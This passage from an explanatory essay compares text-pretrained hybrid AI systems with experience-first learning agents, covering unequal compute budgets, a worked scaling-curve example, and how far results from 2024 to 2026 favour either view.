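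Oak Lab needs longer. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, because a new approach will start well behind one that thousands of people have refined. The founders hope for a new generation of continual learning in the next couple of years, and talk of five to ten years for the 20-watt agent. A comparison in 2027 would therefore be a fair test of Ineffable's forecast but too early to judge Sutton's.

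Unequal spending also makes the comparison harder. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, so Ineffable's $1.1 billion would have paid for less than two months of it. If hybrids stay ahead while spending many times more, that is weak evidence against experience-first systems. But an experience-first system that won with a smaller budget would be stronger evidence for succession than one that won with an equal budget.

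Human text gives hybrids a head start too, because it contains knowledge that people took centuries to discover. Sutton thinks agents that learn from experience will eventually have a similar advantage. Once one agent has learned a great deal, its owners can copy it and let each copy keep learning without repeating the early stages.

Researchers can estimate in advance whether one system will overtake the other by measuring how each improves with computing power. Suppose a hybrid's error rate is $20\,C^{-0.1}$ per cent and an experience-first system's is $80\,C^{-0.2}$ per cent, where C is computing power as a multiple of today's.

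| Computing power | Hybrid's error | Experience-first system's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 5% |

The second system has a higher error rate than the hybrid until C reaches about a million. But by the time C is 1,000, its error rate has fallen from four times the hybrid's to twice, so plotting both curves could already show that they were heading toward a crossing. AlphaGo Zero's curve crossed that of the network trained on human games within a day. Nobody has published a curve for an experience-first system's general abilities.

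### The score on test 5

Hybrids were ahead in most of the contests of 2024 to 2026, including mathematics. Experience-first programs kept their lead in board games and fast motor control, and did better in the ARC-AGI-3 preview. Someone who accepts the foundation claim might have given this pattern a 90% chance. Someone who accepts succession might have given it 60%, because Sutton expects the change to take years and the two companies most committed to it have barely started. The ratio of these chances is only 1.5, so the evidence **favours neither** claim.

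The Go results are much stronger evidence against the broader claim that starting from human examples always makes a system better in the end. Few defenders of pretraining would make that claim today, and Patel explicitly rejects it.

We **cannot yet test** whether an experience-first system can beat the best hybrids across many fields, because nobody has built one that can be compared with them. If Silver's forecast is right, the first evidence could arrive by October 2027, but a win only in Ineffable's own simulated worlds would not answer this question.
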